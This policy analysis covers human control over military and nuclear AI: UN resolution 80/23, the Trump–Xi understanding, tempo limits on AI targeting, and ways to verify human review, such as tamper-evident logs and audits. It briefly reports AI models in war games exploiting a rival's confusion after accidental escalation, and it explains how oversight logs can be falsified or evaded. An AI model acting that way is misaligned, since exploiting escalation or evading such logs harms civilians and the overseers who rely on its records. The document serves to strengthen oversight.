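The broader General Assembly resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This demand should extend to software that warns of an attack or ranks possible responses. According to the Observer Research Foundation, the resolution also calls on states to publish policies and doctrines that put the principle into practice, and to ensure that these systems cannot initiate a decision to use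 nuclear weapons by themselves.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm that it does. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all said before that humans would stay in control. Their votes therefore seem to have objected more to the Assembly spelling out what follows from that principle than to the principle itself. The Observer Research Foundation thinks the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that could restrict their strategy. Klare considers the American vote consistent with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

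Nuclear-armed states also have reason to keep their warning systems secret, because an enemy who knows which sensors feed the software knows which ones to deceive. But a government could keep the sensors secret and still publish a rule that no attack warning reaches the president without confirmation from a source outside the software. The resolution accepts AI in these systems as long as people control and oversee them, so the hope that AI will reduce false alarms is not a good reason to oppose it either.

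A comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, finds interest in the United States, China and Russia in using AI for early warning and to support command decisions. Russian sources also discuss using it to plan retaliation. A pledge about the final decision affects none of these uses. Resolution 80/23 does affect them, but it is not binding, and the powers with the largest arsenals mostly voted against it.

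### What Trump and Xi each described

Trump came to the subject of AI reluctantly. He wrote before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", the Los Angeles Times reports in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control in his public remarks at the White House.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called "SI", short for "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports three versions of the understanding from his interview: that humans should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions",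 and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This statement does not mention military decisions, and it describes what the countries should do rather than what they had agreed to do.

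VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The safest reading is that both leaders favour human control of AI and that one government has publicly applied this to military decisions.

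Even so, the American version goes beyond the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war. Chinese diplomats could quote it if an American system attacked without approval. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in Shenzhen to prepare an action plan on "strategic stability". That plan would be an obvious place to write the understanding down.

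### What "involved" and "major" leave open

One of Bessent's three versions covers any military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. Some hypothetical cases show how much this difference matters.

| Case | A human is involved in every decision | A human is involved in launching every major operation |
|---|---|---|
| Software fires a salvo at a fleet without approval | Broken | Broken |
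| A general approves the same salvo after 20 seconds | Kept | Kept |
| A general starts an operation, and software then selects and orders strikes for 12 hours | Broken | Kept |
| A patrol drone fires on one boat without approval | Broken | Kept, unless one boat counts as major |
| A president orders retaliation within three minutes of a false warning | Kept | Kept |

The general and the president, who use decision-support, satisfy both versions. "Involved" requires a person to take part but does not specify how much that person must know, how much time they must have, or whether they must be realistically able to refuse.

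The phrase "decisions that SI makes" is also a problem because decision-support software does not make decisions. A government could argue that the understanding does not apply to such software, or that it does apply and the commander's signature satisfies it. Under either reading, the headquarters would not have to change anything.

"Major" is a poor threshold for preventing escalation, because many crises start with small actions. The shell that hits the survey ship is a single shot, and whether it becomes a major event depends partly on how the other state reacts. A threshold based on the target would work better. The two governments could require human approval for any attack on the other's territory, ships, aircraft, satellites or warning systems, whatever its size. Defences that must fire at incoming missiles within seconds would need an exception.

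"Involved" also needs a better definition. A narrow one could require that the person see at least one piece of evidence that the software did not produce, and be able to choose an option that it did not propose. Unlike either of Bessent's versions, this definition would address the false warning in the last row of the table.

Both governments have reasons to keep the terms loose. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He warns that commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war if there are no clear limits on which decisions people must make. In the United States, Frudd reports, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, seven weeks before Bessent's interview. The understanding does not clearly conflict with either plan.

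### The channel for AI incidents

At the September summit, the two governments took a more practical step, agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

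Much about it is undecided. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash would call for different experts. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines one country's AI agents entering the other's infrastructure on their own. It is unclear how the first government would convince the second that the intrusion was not deliberate.

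The same difficulty would arise after a mistaken strike. A state that fired by accident would call to say so, but a state that wanted to delay the response to a real attack might make the same call. In Payne's games, models that had escalated by accident sometimes treated their rival's confusion as an advantage. A caller is more believable if the two staffs already know each other and have dealt honestly with smaller incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, call for such regular contact before a crisis.

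The decision-time relation also limits the channel's usefulness. If a leader has three minutes and reaching the right person takes two, one minute remains for the explanation and the decision. The channel is therefore more useful early in a crisis, such as after the shell hits the survey ship, than once a warning system reports missiles. Whether hotlines and agreed pauses can slow the later stages is a separate question.

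The two militaries have their own contacts. They held a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and talks on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September the governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A strike that follows a wrong recommendation from software would be both an AI incident and a military one, so the staff responsible for each kind of incident could assume that the other staff was handling it. The two governments could avoid this by each naming one duty officer who must answer in either case.

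## Proposals to limit operational tempo

No existing government commitment on military AI would stop a headquarters from doubling its target list and halving the time for each review, but a few organisations and individuals have proposed rules that might. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the most exact proposal, asking Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, suggests that a second officer approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm.

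Other proposals are less specific. *Governing Acceleration* (2026), an essay in the Oxford Political Review by Anisha Mohammed, an undergraduate, argues for deliberate "friction", such as delays for high-risk decisions. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes an agreement between states on incidents involving autonomous systems.

These proposals leave many details open. The designs marked "illustrative" in the table and the numbers in the worked examples fill some of these gaps so that the ideas can be tested. They do not come from any government or organisation.

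| Measure | What it restrains | Where the idea comes from | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | How fast a person may approve one target | Americans for Responsible Innovation for five seconds; the version scaled to civilian harm is illustrative | Any AI recommendation to attack |
| Cap on approvals | How many targets one reviewer may approve in a shift | Illustrative | The reviewer reaches the cap |
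| Mandatory pause | Use of a system after an error, or the next step in an escalating conflict | Afina's consultations and Oxford Political Review; the exact triggers are illustrative | A wrong strike, or a plan that crosses a set threshold |
| Closed decisions | What staff may ask the software to recommend | Human Rights Watch for all targeting; the narrower list is illustrative | The type of decision |
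| Measures between states | How fast one state reacts to another's mistake | CNAS; the agreed pause is illustrative | An incident, or an activity that a rival could misread |

### Minimum review times

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its five-second minimum mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form a basic picture of the traffic, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. Its companion article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, takes an upper limit from research on telling friend from foe, in which people did worse when position data arrived about ten seconds late. But that finding shows the effect of old information, not of longer thought, so it is a weak reason to keep the minimum short.

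Five seconds may be enough time to notice that something on a radar screen looks wrong, but not to open a target file. At five seconds each, ten reviewers could approve 1,000 targets in under nine minutes. The 20 seconds per name that one source reported from Gaza would also meet the minimum. The group calls five seconds a floor and would accept longer windows where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous. A headquarters that approves buildings from a list would need a much longer window.

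If a rule required at least 15 minutes of review for every target that software recommends, one reviewer could approve at most four targets an hour, and ten reviewers working 12 hours each could approve at most 480. If the software recommended 1,000 targets that day, the commander would have to raise the number of reviewers to 21, drop 520 targets, or break the rule and allow only 7.2 minutes for each. Eleven more officers would be a small burden for an army whose software lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. Dropping targets would at least make someone decide which ones matter.

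Setting the same minimum time for every target is wasteful, because a missile battery in open desert gets as much time as an apartment block. The minimum could instead rise with the civilian harm that staff expect.

| Expected civilian harm | Minimum time | Targets | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 700 | 58 h 20 min |
| Some | 15 minutes | 250 | 62 h 30 min |
| Many people at risk | 60 minutes | 50 | 50 h |

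The total is 170 hours and 50 minutes, so 15 reviewers, six fewer than under the flat rule, could check all 1,000 targets in 12 hours. The 50 most dangerous strikes would get an hour of review each.

This design relies on an estimate that may be wrong. The school in Minab could have been assigned to the five-minute group. A better rule would put any target without recent, independent evidence in the 60-minute group, whatever the estimate. Staff would then have a reason to look for a new picture, because finding one would shorten the wait.

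A defence ministry could set the minimum time before approval through doctrine and have the software lock the approval button until then. A legislature could also require it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House committee's version of the 2027 US defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems used in target development and "engagement recommendation". Those guidelines would be a natural place for a minimum time, although the reported text does not contain one.

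**Missile defence.** Every version of the rule needs an exception for weapons that intercept incoming fire. Some systems that protect tanks must hit a rocket-propelled grenade within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part in the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore exempt systems that engage munitions rather than people, vehicles or aircraft. But the software may misidentify its target. In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, so an exemption that relied on the software's classification would have applied to the jet. Air-defence forces would need extra safeguards, such as protected flight corridors in which the automatic mode stays off.

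Delaying a strike can also kill civilians, for example when a launcher is about to fire at a town. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, a wrong strike kills six civilians on average, and 15 more minutes of review would catch half of the errors. The delay then saves an average of 0.3 lives per target (0.1 × 0.5 × 6). If a correctly identified launcher has a 20 per cent chance of firing during those minutes and would kill three people, the delay loses an average of 0.54 lives (0.9 × 0.2 × 3), so the commander should not wait. Waiting saves more lives than it loses when the chance of firing is below about 11 per cent, and for a warehouse where nothing has moved for a month, that chance is close to zero.

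Americans for Responsible Innovation would let operational commanders waive the five-second requirement when a mission demands it, provided that Congress is notified. This exception is dangerously broad, because a command with a daily quota of strikes could call every strike necessary to its mission. An emergency exception should therefore depend on evidence that the target is about to attack someone. A named commander would have to invoke it for each target and explain the decision afterwards.

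An officer can wait out a mandatory 15-minute delay without thinking about the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that operators need training, a usable interface and superiors who expect them to question the software, as well as time. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. More time with the same screen would not reveal the options that the software left out.

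A minimum review time should therefore come with specific checks for the reviewer to make. The Cove's article outlines five questions for a legal officer to ask before an AI-recommended strike, including whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. In the article's scenario, however, the legal officer gets only 30 seconds of a 90-second decision window. The article also proposes that each unit set a maximum delay for its second approving officer. A maximum protects the tempo of operations, but if it is too short, the second officer will just confirm the first officer's decision.

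### Caps on approvals per reviewer

A cap of 48 approvals per reviewer per 12-hour shift would let ten reviewers approve up to 480 targets, the same number as under the 15-minute minimum review time, while letting them spend most of their time on the difficult cases. A reviewer could get around the minimum by opening five files at once and approving them all after 15 minutes, but under the cap would still be limited to 48 approvals.

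On its own, the cap would let a reviewer approve 48 targets in 16 minutes, at 20 seconds each, so it works best with a short minimum review time per target. Only approvals should count towards the cap. If refusals counted too, a commander who wanted a longer strike list would press reviewers not to use up their allowance on refusals.

A higher headquarters would set the cap, which could be lower for night shifts, and the software would keep the count. The text that 35 governments endorsed at the 2026 REAIM summit lists fatigue among the factors that should determine how people are involved, but it specifies no hours or limits. When an unexpected attack brings hundreds of urgent targets, the command should call in reserve reviewers before anyone lifts the cap.

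The easiest way to evade these limits is to bundle several targets into one approval. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded decision-makers in future wars will relieve bottlenecks by combining decisions. If one click on a list of 50 buildings counts as one approval, neither a floor nor a cap would constrain much, so the rule would have to count every building and every person separately. A command could also give clerks the authority to approve targets, so the rule needs to define who qualifies as a reviewer.

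Unlike the floor, the cap gives commanders a reason to use scarce approvals on large targets, which in a city tend to have more people around them. To offset this, the cap could count a strike with high expected harm as several approvals.

### Pauses after errors and at escalation thresholds

The UN's disarmament research institute ran an exercise at regional consultations on military AI in 2025 in which participants had to respond to a malfunction. Afina reports that their suggestions included suspending the system immediately, sending specialists to find the source of the fault and communicating with the states affected. The participants did not settle how long a suspension should last.

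A credible report that a strike hit a protected site should be enough to trigger a pause. If a pause begins only once investigators blame the software, officials can avoid it by blaming people, as American officials did at first after Minab. Once the pause is triggered, a commander outside the targeting cell would suspend all recommendations that rest on the same source as the strike. The suspension would last for a fixed period, such as 24 hours, while staff check other entries of the same age. After Minab, staff would have rechecked every site whose record nobody had updated for years.

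Officers could still attack targets they had confirmed from other evidence, and air defences would keep working. The narrow scope would also limit what an enemy could gain by inventing a civilian disaster to trigger a pause.

An army that pauses an automated system must also test what happens when the pause is lifted, because restarting can be dangerous too. After the Tornado accident, the US Army ordered Patriot launchers to stay on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer later ordered launchers back to ready status as a preparation, and the system engaged automatically, shooting down an American aircraft.

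Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic pauses. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. Very short halts can work too. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second pause in one futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices steadied. China introduced halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016 but dropped them after four trading days. The market had hit both limits on two of those days, and many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

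A targeting staff could likewise approve its whole backlog when it sees a pause coming. A pause triggered by a single event, such as a report of a wrong strike, is harder to anticipate than one triggered by a running total. Staff should also have to review the backlog again afterwards, so that the end of the pause does not release hundreds of strikes at once.

Oxford Political Review suggests mandatory human review at key escalation thresholds and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations. The threshold could be the first attack on another state's territory, forces or warning systems, a target-based test that would also suit the US-China pledges. The defence minister would have to wait an hour and hear from the challenge team before approving such an attack, except when the force is intercepting an attack in progress. A government could not evade this rule by dividing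 a large operation into small steps, but it could falsely claim that an attack was in progress.

The comparison with stock exchanges fails in an important respect, because an exchange can stop all trading at once, while a state that pauses in a war has no assurance that its enemy will do the same.

### Decisions closed to AI recommendation

Some decisions might be better made without any AI recommendation, which would return them to the speed of human staff work. The moratorium that Human Rights Watch proposes would remove AI recommendations from all targeting decisions.

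A narrower list could bar AI systems from recommending the use of nuclear weapons, an attack on another state's nuclear forces or warning systems, or the killing of a named person on the basis of indirect evidence such as phone records. The nuclear part has some military support. CNAS quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who said in 2019, when he headed the Pentagon's AI centre, that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause over adopting AI. Participants in Afina's exercise suggested banning AI systems from operating in zones around sensitive infrastructure and protected sites.

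This rule applies to certain types of decision, so nobody has to measure time to follow it, and the defence ministry can apply it by having the supplier disable the function. The main exception should be for warnings. Software that detects a clinic beside the target, or a fault in a missile alarm, should report it even when it is not allowed to recommend an attack.

A rule that covered only the word "recommend" would be easy to evade. A system could list a person first, as a 94 per cent match, and the officer would understand what to do. The rule would therefore also have to prohibit ranking and scoring for the closed decisions. Even then, an officer could copy the facts into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for advice, so the ban would have to apply to the decision, whatever product the officer used.

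### Agreements between states

The most encouraging precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s their ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a Soviet bomber crashed in May 1968 while flying dangerously low over an American aircraft carrier off Norway.

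The agreement covers behaviour that sailors can see. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the two sides may not simulate attacks on each other's ships or shine lights at their bridges. They normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year. Smith notes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

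The annual meeting proved useful in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing one of its ships in the Barents Sea and considered postponing the meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the Americans went to Moscow, though they declined most of the social events. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, it stopped. American pilots also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. That is an official's impression rather than a published count, but both navies evidently found the meetings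 useful. *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (U.S. Navy, 2021) shows that they were still holding them nearly fifty years after the signing.

The same approach has worked less well between the United States and China, whose agreements of 1998 and 2014 did not end dangerous encounters. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) found that the rules were adequate and that the problem was motives. China regarded American surveillance off its coast as hostile and harassed the ships to discourage it, and rules against incidents do little when one side wants them to happen. The Soviet Union had signed its agreement because both sides feared escalation, both increasingly watched each other at sea, and relations were improving.

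CNAS proposes adapting the 1972 agreement to autonomous systems, with rules on how they behave near foreign forces, exchanges of information about where they operate and perhaps a hotline. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* also calls for such an agreement. The existing agreement leaves a gap for uncrewed aircraft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) points out that when a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 and then struck it, the manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

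Decision-support is harder for an agreement to cover than drones are. CNAS argues that other states can watch what a drone does even if they cannot inspect its code. Nobody outside a headquarters can watch an officer review a file, so an agreement would have to regulate what happens after a wrong recommendation. The United States and the Soviet Union took a step in this direction in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of unexplained missile incidents or interference with their warning systems. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) describes a related US-Russian agreement that lets either side report interference with its command networks and requires the other to quickly stop any that it is causing. Similar wording could cover false data that one side feeds into the other's targeting software.

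A new clause might require a state that strikes foreign forces by mistake to say so over a hotline within 30 minutes. Both sides would then pause strikes in the area for an hour, except to stop an attack in progress. If a shell hit a survey ship in a strait, for example, the pause would come before any launchers moved. A state could abuse the clause by calling a deliberate strike a mistake and using the hour to prepare another. The clause should therefore also forbid both sides from bringing up new forces during the pause. Satellites could partly check compliance.

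Alberque and colleagues find that modest, clearly defined notification agreements between two states have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed. The United States and Russia still notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, but their plan for a joint centre to exchange warning data collapsed over missile defence and mistrust. A duty to report mistakes would be modest in this sense, but a duty to let a rival watch a targeting cell would be intrusive.

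### Whether rivals would keep the limits

The main objection to all these rules is that the side that obeys them may lose. An article from the National Defense University argues that the tempo of AI-based action brings more advantage than slowly developing norms do. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo calls for eliminating "bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. A mandatory minimum review time would look like such a barrier.

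The problem resembles a game in which two states each choose whether to keep a tempo limit or drop it. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for state A and the second is how good it is for state B.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops the limit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the limit, A gets 1 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the limit in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop the limit and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

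The result changes if being the only fast side is worth 2 instead of 4. This could happen because the rival's forces would survive a sudden attack, or because hurried strikes waste missiles on wrong targets and bring other countries into the war. A state that expects its rival to keep the limit now prefers to keep it too. But one that expects its rival to drop the limit will still drop it, so trust matters. If p is the chance that the rival keeps the limit, restraint is the better choice when:

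**3p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/2**

Exceptions can make restraint easier. If exempting missile defence raises a state's payoff from 0 to 0.5 when it keeps the limit and its rival does not, the state needs to be only a little more than one-third confident that its rival will keep the limit too.

Restraint can also survive the original dilemma if the two states meet repeatedly and each drops the limit for good once it catches the other cheating. The cheater gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If the cheating stays hidden for three rounds, that chance must be at least about 69 per cent to deter it. Secret headquarters therefore make any such agreement harder to sustain, because they help to hide cheating.

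This helps explain why the agreement at sea lasted. The two fleets met constantly, each saw at once what the other did, and no single encounter was likely to decide a war. On the first night of a war, there may be no later round to protect, and a fast first strike may be worth far more than 4. CNAS gives the example of the old rules for capturing merchant ships, which a submarine could follow only by surfacing and exposing itself to attack. The result in the First World War was unrestricted submarine warfare. Rivals are thus more likely to observe tempo limits during patrols and crises than after a major war has begun.

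Efforts to take nuclear missiles off high alert show how far one state can go without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers and several hundred older missiles off alert, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Bush gave up little, since the missiles were already due for retirement. Proposals to do the same with modern missiles, for example by storing the warheads separately, have made much less progress. Critics fear that in a crisis both sides would race to return their missiles to alert, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike.

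A review floor has a similar weakness, because an officer can remove it by changing a setting. A state is less likely to remove it if it already employs enough reviewers to keep up in a war. States should therefore set a floor that their forces could meet on their busiest day, and commanders should practise under it in exercises.

For much of targeting, the disadvantage is smaller than the objection suggests. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that requiring a person to decide keeps the whole cycle at human speed, but it applies this only to decisions where the gap in speed between attacker and defender settles the outcome. It accepts that people add value in planning and intelligence analysis, where most target files originate. When a command plans its aircraft orders two days ahead, as US Central Command typically does, a 15-minute review need not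 delay any aircraft, provided there are enough reviewers.

A state could adopt that part of the rule without waiting for its rivals. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that Shugart similarly wants the United States and its allies to follow new safety rules for uncrewed systems in the Pacific even if China refuses. For fixed targets, the cost would mostly be salaries. For a launcher that may move in ten minutes, waiting could mean losing the target, so a government is unlikely to accept more than a short minimum delay with a broad exception unless its rival does too.

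## How human control could be verified

Rivals that agree to limit operational tempo need some way to check what happens inside each other's headquarters. Verification, which means gathering and assessing evidence that a party is keeping a commitment, would have to rely more on records, interviews and tests than on satellites.

### What a state would have to show

An official's assurance that humans make the final decisions is too vague to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines similar claims by companies, such as that a person approves every external email a firm's AI agent sends. Zhao argues that a checkable claim must name the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. The parties must also agree beforehand on how to reach a verdict from the records. The understanding between Trump and Xi meets none of these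 conditions and, according to VOA, appears in no written statement.

An army could make a checkable claim about one month of strikes, for example that an authorised officer approved each target after at least 15 minutes with the file open. The evidence would have to show that:

- a particular person approved this particular target before the strike
- that person had recent information, enough time and the authority to refuse
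- the records cover every strike, including the embarrassing ones

Such a claim is easier to disprove than to support. One strike without an approval disproves it if the approval log is complete, while supporting it takes evidence about every strike. If the log for an hour is lost, Zhao's verdict for that hour is "undecidable", because an officer may have approved the strikes even though no record survives.

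In Zhao's invented example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm an email. But the separate server that issues permissions had no permission on file for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's rule. The approval in a targeting record should likewise specify the coordinates and the version of the file the officer saw. Otherwise, staff could change either after the officer had signed.

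No record can show what an officer understood when reviewing a particular target, such as a warehouse. Tests with planted errors can measure only how well reviewers judge as a group.

### Why inspectors cannot count software

Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted and measured objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that monitoring nuclear agreements relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards.

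A targeting program looks the same from outside whether its approval button unlocks after 15 minutes or 15 seconds, and an administrator can change the setting overnight. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) describes the same difficulty with armed drones. Armed forces would consider an inspection of their control software much too intrusive, and even if they allowed one, they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

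One response is to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this idea to Hickey, who drew it from a treaty on nuclear missiles. It offers little help with tempo limits, because the same program would be permitted at one speed and prohibited at another. Inspectors would have to check how people used the program, mostly afterwards. Six methods could supply evidence of this.

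| Method | Inputs | Output | Secrecy cost | Ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Files, approvals and times | Proof that nobody altered the records later | Low until someone opens the records | Leave decisions out, or record false ones |
| National audit | A random sample of records | An estimate of how often staff break the rule | Low abroad, since cleared nationals do the work | Hide files, or choose compliant auditors |
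| Inquiry after an incident | Records, witnesses and evidence from the site | An account of one strike | High, but limited to one case | Delay, or withhold the report |
| Inspection of staffing | Rosters, workloads and interviews | The longest average review that was possible | Medium | Borrow staff for the visit |
| Demonstration | Reviewers, software and files with planted errors | The share of errors caught | Medium to high | Send the best team, or rehearse |
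| Outside inference | Strike times, satellite images and wreckage | Grounds for suspicion | None for the state under observation | Approve lists in advance, or slow down when watched |

### Tamper-evident decision logs

A decision log records what the software recommended, what evidence the officer saw, when the officer opened the file and what the officer decided. An outsider also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. The usual tool for checking this is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record. Changing one character of the record changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.

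In a hash chain, each code depends on both the current record and the previous code. Suppose a toy version logs three reviews lasting 15, 2 and 20 minutes, with a starting code of 10. For each review, the system multiplies the previous code by 3, adds the minutes and keeps the last two digits, which gives 45, 37 and 31. If someone later changes the 2 minutes to 16 to make the second review look longer, the second code becomes 51 and the third becomes 73. An inspector who wrote down the original final code, 31, can see that the log has been altered. Real hashes are so long that finding a different record with the same code is practically impossible.

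The technique is old and widely used. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and cites Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites, as a related design that works at internet scale. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, adds a way to erase sensitive contents later while keeping proof that each decision took place. An army could use this to protect an informant named in a file, but an inspector could then no longer judge whether the evidence was good.

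Whoever controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate every code. They can also cut off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain (*BioFirewall*, 2026). The remedy for both is for someone else to hold the latest code.

A hash chain also cannot reveal a decision that nobody entered. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an AI agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. Inspectors therefore need to compare a targeting cell's log with a record that the cell does not write, such as the air staff's orders or the armourers' count of missiles used. They could then look for strikes without approvals, and for approvals that led to neither a strike nor a cancellation. The armourers belong to the same army, so this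 comparison makes cheating harder mainly because more people would have to take part.

### Gubrud and Altmann's proposal

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed a scheme to show that a person had ordered each attack by a remotely operated weapon. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers. It has four steps:

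1. The control console stores what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software everyone knows, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order.
3. The console sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot.
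4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes. If they later suspect that a weapon acted alone, the state hands over the original record and they check it against the code.

The organisation holds no military secrets in the meantime. In Altmann's 2024 version, it would request records months after an attack, when they no longer matter to the fighting, choosing them at random or because something looked suspicious. He expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, but says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

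The scheme would need changes for decision-support, because a validation board may approve a warehouse as a target days before a crew bombs it, whereas a drone fires soon after its operator gives the order. The records of the recommendation, the board's approval and the aircraft's orders would all have to carry the same identifier for the target. The log should also include rejected recommendations, since a cell that never rejects any is probably not reviewing them carefully.

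If the organisation's database leaked, the time stamps would show a rival how many targets a command approves per hour. The drone proposal does not address this problem, and Gubrud and Altmann write that a leak would reveal only gibberish. The command could hide its tempo by submitting one combined code each day, but staff would then have until the evening to invent approvals, because a hash proves only that a record has not changed since the command submitted its code.

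Even an accurate log can mislead, because an officer can wait out the 15 minutes without reviewing anything. Software could record which images the officer opened, but officers who know this may click through all of them. The log is strong evidence of who approved what and when, but it does little to show that the officer exercised judgement.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a different kind of record, which would tie every AI system to an identified legal person and check its actions against machine-readable rules as it runs. They discuss treating a military mission plan as one such set of rules. This would help establish who is accountable for the plan, but the officer who approves it may know nothing about a building that the software later proposes as a target under it.

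### How many records an auditor must draw

A state's own inspectors are the easiest people to admit to a targeting cell because they can hold security clearances. The American declaration of 2023, quoted in Perry World House's *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), already provides a political basis for this. It calls for states to develop military AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit.

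Auditors cannot read every file, so they would draw a random sample. If staff broke the rule in a share p of all decisions, the chance that one random record is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n records are all clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

**chance of drawing at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If staff broke the rule in 5 per cent of decisions, an auditor who samples 59 records has about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one violation. If they broke it in 1 per cent, the auditor needs 299 records for the same chance. At two hours per file, the larger sample would take one auditor about 15 working weeks. These figures hold only if the auditor, not the command, picks the records and the total number of records is large.

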